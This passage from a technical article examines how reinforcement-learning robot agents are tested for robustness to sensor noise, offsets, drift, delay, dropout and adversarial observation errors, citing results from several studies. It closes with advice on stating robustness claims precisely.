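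Averaging explains much of the difference. The policy acts 15 times per second, so averaging over one second would cut independent 3 cm errors to about 0.8 cm for a part that stays still. Averaging would leave a constant 3 cm offset unchanged. The policy could correct the offset only by using other information, such as the joint angles at which the fingers meet resistance.

A good score under noise can also mean that the agent barely uses the noisy sensor. Pei and colleagues suggest that the history of joint angles may account for some of the robustness. The marker task, in which the hand caps a pen, gives clearer evidence because the full policy did use the position estimates there. It earned a reward of 1280, compared with only 338 for the policy without them. The full policy's reward fell to 964 with 3 cm Gaussian noise and to 671 with a 3 cm offset, so the offset reduced the reward about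 twice as much as the noise.

A tester who adds an offset should report whether it is the same for both parts. A badly calibrated camera tends to shift both position estimates together, which leaves the parts' relative position nearly correct. Separate offsets would make the parts appear aligned when they are not.

Other common faults also persist over time:

- **Drift.** A drifting sensor has an error that changes slowly. Suppose the correlation between successive errors is 0.99. For estimating a constant quantity, 1,000 such readings are worth about six independent ones. Over a ten-second syringe attempt, slow drift is almost the same as a constant offset, so the offset results are a reasonable guide to its effect.
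- **Delay.** A late reading places a moving body behind its true position, so the error always points the same way. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, delays cost a hopping robot about two-thirds of its score. On a simulated humanoid, the two highest-scoring policies survived only about a quarter of the time when their actions arrived late.
- **Dropout.** A sensor can stop reporting altogether. When the tracking software used by Pei and colleagues has no valid estimate, it repeats the last accepted one for up to 120 frames, or four seconds at the camera's frame rate. The repeated reading looks perfectly steady while its error grows as the part moves.

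Pei and colleagues also measured tracking errors while covering part of a stationary object. Most valid estimates were within 1.5 cm of the estimate for the uncovered object, but severe covering could cause large errors or make the tracker lose the object. During assembly, the fingers cover the parts, so the error depends on the agent's actions. The formal model behind the distractor tests excludes such noise.

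### Average error and worst-case error

Random noise also rarely points in the direction that does the most harm. Let g be the gradient of one motor command with respect to the agent's d inputs. The command is most sensitive to input changes along g, and a small input error δ changes the command by about g · δ.

If δ is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every input, its length is about σ√d, but the change it causes in the command, g · δ, has a standard deviation of only σ|g|. An adversary who aims an error of the same length along g changes the command by σ√d|g|, which is √d times as much. This factor is about 5 for the walker's 24 readings and 252 for the 63,504 numbers in an image observation.

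Timing increases the gap between random and adversarial errors. Independent random errors push a leg one way and then the other, and the leg's inertia smooths out much of the effect. An adversary can push the leg the same way at every step, or wait to push until the foot is about to land.

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) tested the same trained agents under random and adversarial observation errors. Both kinds of error kept every reading within a fixed distance ε of its true value. The random errors were uniform over that range. The adversarial attacks included reinforcement-learning agents trained to lower the victim's return. The table gives average returns, and its last column shows the return under the most damaging attack. Returns on these robots are not capped at 1000.

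| Robot | Agent | No error | Random error | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 5917 | 5674 | -128 |
| HalfCheetah | SAC | 10,985 | 6411 | -51 |
| Hopper | PPO | 3018 | 3122 | 871 |
| Hopper | SAC | 3199 | 3213 | 2979 |
| Walker2d | PPO | 3895 | 3953 | 540 |
| Walker2d | SAC | 5866 | 5601 | 337 |
| Ant | PPO | 5628 | 5586 | -404 |
| Ant | SAC | 6583 | 996 | -1953 |

On HalfCheetah, PPO loses 4% of its return to random errors and all of it to the worst attack. SAC on Hopper loses only 7% to the worst attack, but SAC on Ant, a four-legged robot with 111 readings, loses 85% to random errors alone. A tester therefore can't assume that random noise is harmless, or estimate the worst case by multiplying the random loss by a fixed factor.

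The choice of test can also reverse a ranking. Nakanishi and colleagues developed VALT-EPS, a version of SAC that trains against simulated worst-case observations. On HalfCheetah with random errors, it scores 5900 and plain SAC scores 6411. Under the worst attack, VALT-EPS scores 4647, while SAC falls to -51. This robustness comes with a lower return in the clean task, where VALT-EPS scores 6027, little more than half of SAC's return.

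Training on random noise does not protect an agent against adversarial attacks as well as it does against random noise. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes PPO agents trained with random noise on their actions. On Walker2d, they scored 4366 without noise, 4393 with random noise and 899 under the strongest attack. Both the noise and the attack altered actions, so the result is only indirect evidence about robustness to altered observations.

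For images too, the size of a change is a poor predictor of how much it hurts performance. Chen and colleagues tested a large model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. The strongest blur changed the images by only 13% on their measure, yet performance fell to about a third of normal. Brightness changes altered the images seven times as much but barely reduced performance.

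The worst-attack scores are upper limits on the true worst-case scores, because a stronger attack might lower them further. They also cover only the median-scoring agent for each method, over 20 episodes. An agent that could withstand every error within a limit would also withstand random errors within that limit, but a test covers only the attacks tried. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that one adversarially trained driving agent sometimes changed its actions noticeably under small random errors, so agents that pass adversarial tests still need to be tested with random errors.

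### The case for simple tests

Gaussian noise still seems worth testing, even if these results may make it look artificial. Luo and colleagues argue for tests that are "conceptually simple yet empirically challenging", and name Gaussian pixel noise and random projection as examples. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a benchmark for teams of agents, describes Gaussian noise as fairly easy to counter but treats it as an essential baseline.

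One practical argument for testing with random noise is that the noise does not depend on the agent's policy, so every agent faces the same noise distribution and repeating the test takes little computation. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that testing with learned attacks requires training new attackers for each policy, which takes substantial computation. Two agents' scores may then differ partly because one attacker learned better than the other.

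The better argument for a simple test is that it makes the cause of a failure easier to identify. With distractor noise, any loss of performance comes from the agent or its training, whereas when a robot hand drops a bottle cap, the cause could be the camera, the tracker, the simulator's model of friction or the policy. In a simple noise test, Luo and colleagues could add one component at a time, and they found that self-prediction and LayerNorm work much better together than separately.

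This defence works best when an agent fails. An agent that cannot ignore 32 irrelevant inputs, despite exact readings and millions of steps of practice, has a specific weakness that its designer can try to fix. Success is much less informative about other conditions. In the image tasks, MICo had the highest average return of all the agents with colour videos but only the fourth highest with Gaussian noise, so the noise results would have been a poor basis for choosing an agent to handle moving scenery.

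A simple test can reveal only the weaknesses that its noise can trigger. A test with independent noise cannot reveal that an agent mistakes slow drift for movement, because the noise never drifts. To cover more of what goes wrong with real sensors, a tester can correlate successive noise values, add a constant offset, or raise σ after training. These changes keep the main advantage of the simple test, because each has a single setting that the tester controls as exactly as σ.

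### Rewriting a claim of robustness

Suppose a paper's abstract says, "Our agent is robust to noisy observations, even when the noise is 40 times stronger." Its agents learn walker/walk from 24 exact readings and 32 channels of independent Gaussian noise. The researchers train new agents at each of five noise levels, from σ = 0.2 to σ = 8, and test each agent at the level it was trained on. The average return over 12 seeds is between 940 and 960 at every level.

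The results are good, but the sentence misdescribes them. "Noisy observations" suggests inaccurate readings, but every reading was exact. "Even when the noise is 40 times stronger" suggests that one agent faced a 40-fold increase, but each agent faced only one noise level. "Robust" is unqualified, although the evidence covers only one task and one kind of noise.

On walker/walk, agents learned to ignore 32 irrelevant Gaussian inputs at each of five noise levels (σ = 0.2 to 8). Average returns over 12 seeds were 940 to 960, with the same noise level in training and testing.

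Each stronger claim needs a further test.

| Claim | Further test |
|---|---|
| The agent tolerates stronger irrelevant noise than it trained with. | Train at σ = 1, freeze the agent, and test it at σ = 2, 4 and 8. |
| The agent copes with inaccurate sensors. | Add errors to the 24 readings in training and testing, and compare the agent with one that uses a good filter. |
| The agent copes with faulty sensors it has not trained with. | Freeze the agent, then add offsets, drift, delay and dropout, first separately and then together. |
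| The agent works with a particular real sensor. | Replay errors recorded from that sensor, then test on the robot, where the agent's movements can affect the errors. |
| The agent ignores unfamiliar backgrounds. | Train from images, then test with unseen still images and colour videos, including subjects absent from training. |
| The agent withstands the worst errors of a given size. | Train several kinds of attacker against each agent, and report the error limit and the lowest return. |
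| The agent is robust to distribution shift. | Change the starting states, observations, dynamics and action execution separately, and name every change tested. |

The first of these tests takes little compute because it reuses agents that the researchers have already trained. It can also quantify the claim. If the agents trained at σ = 1 keep their return at σ = 2 but lose half of it at σ = 4, the researchers can report this in the abstract, and an engineer can compare those limits with the robot's operating conditions.
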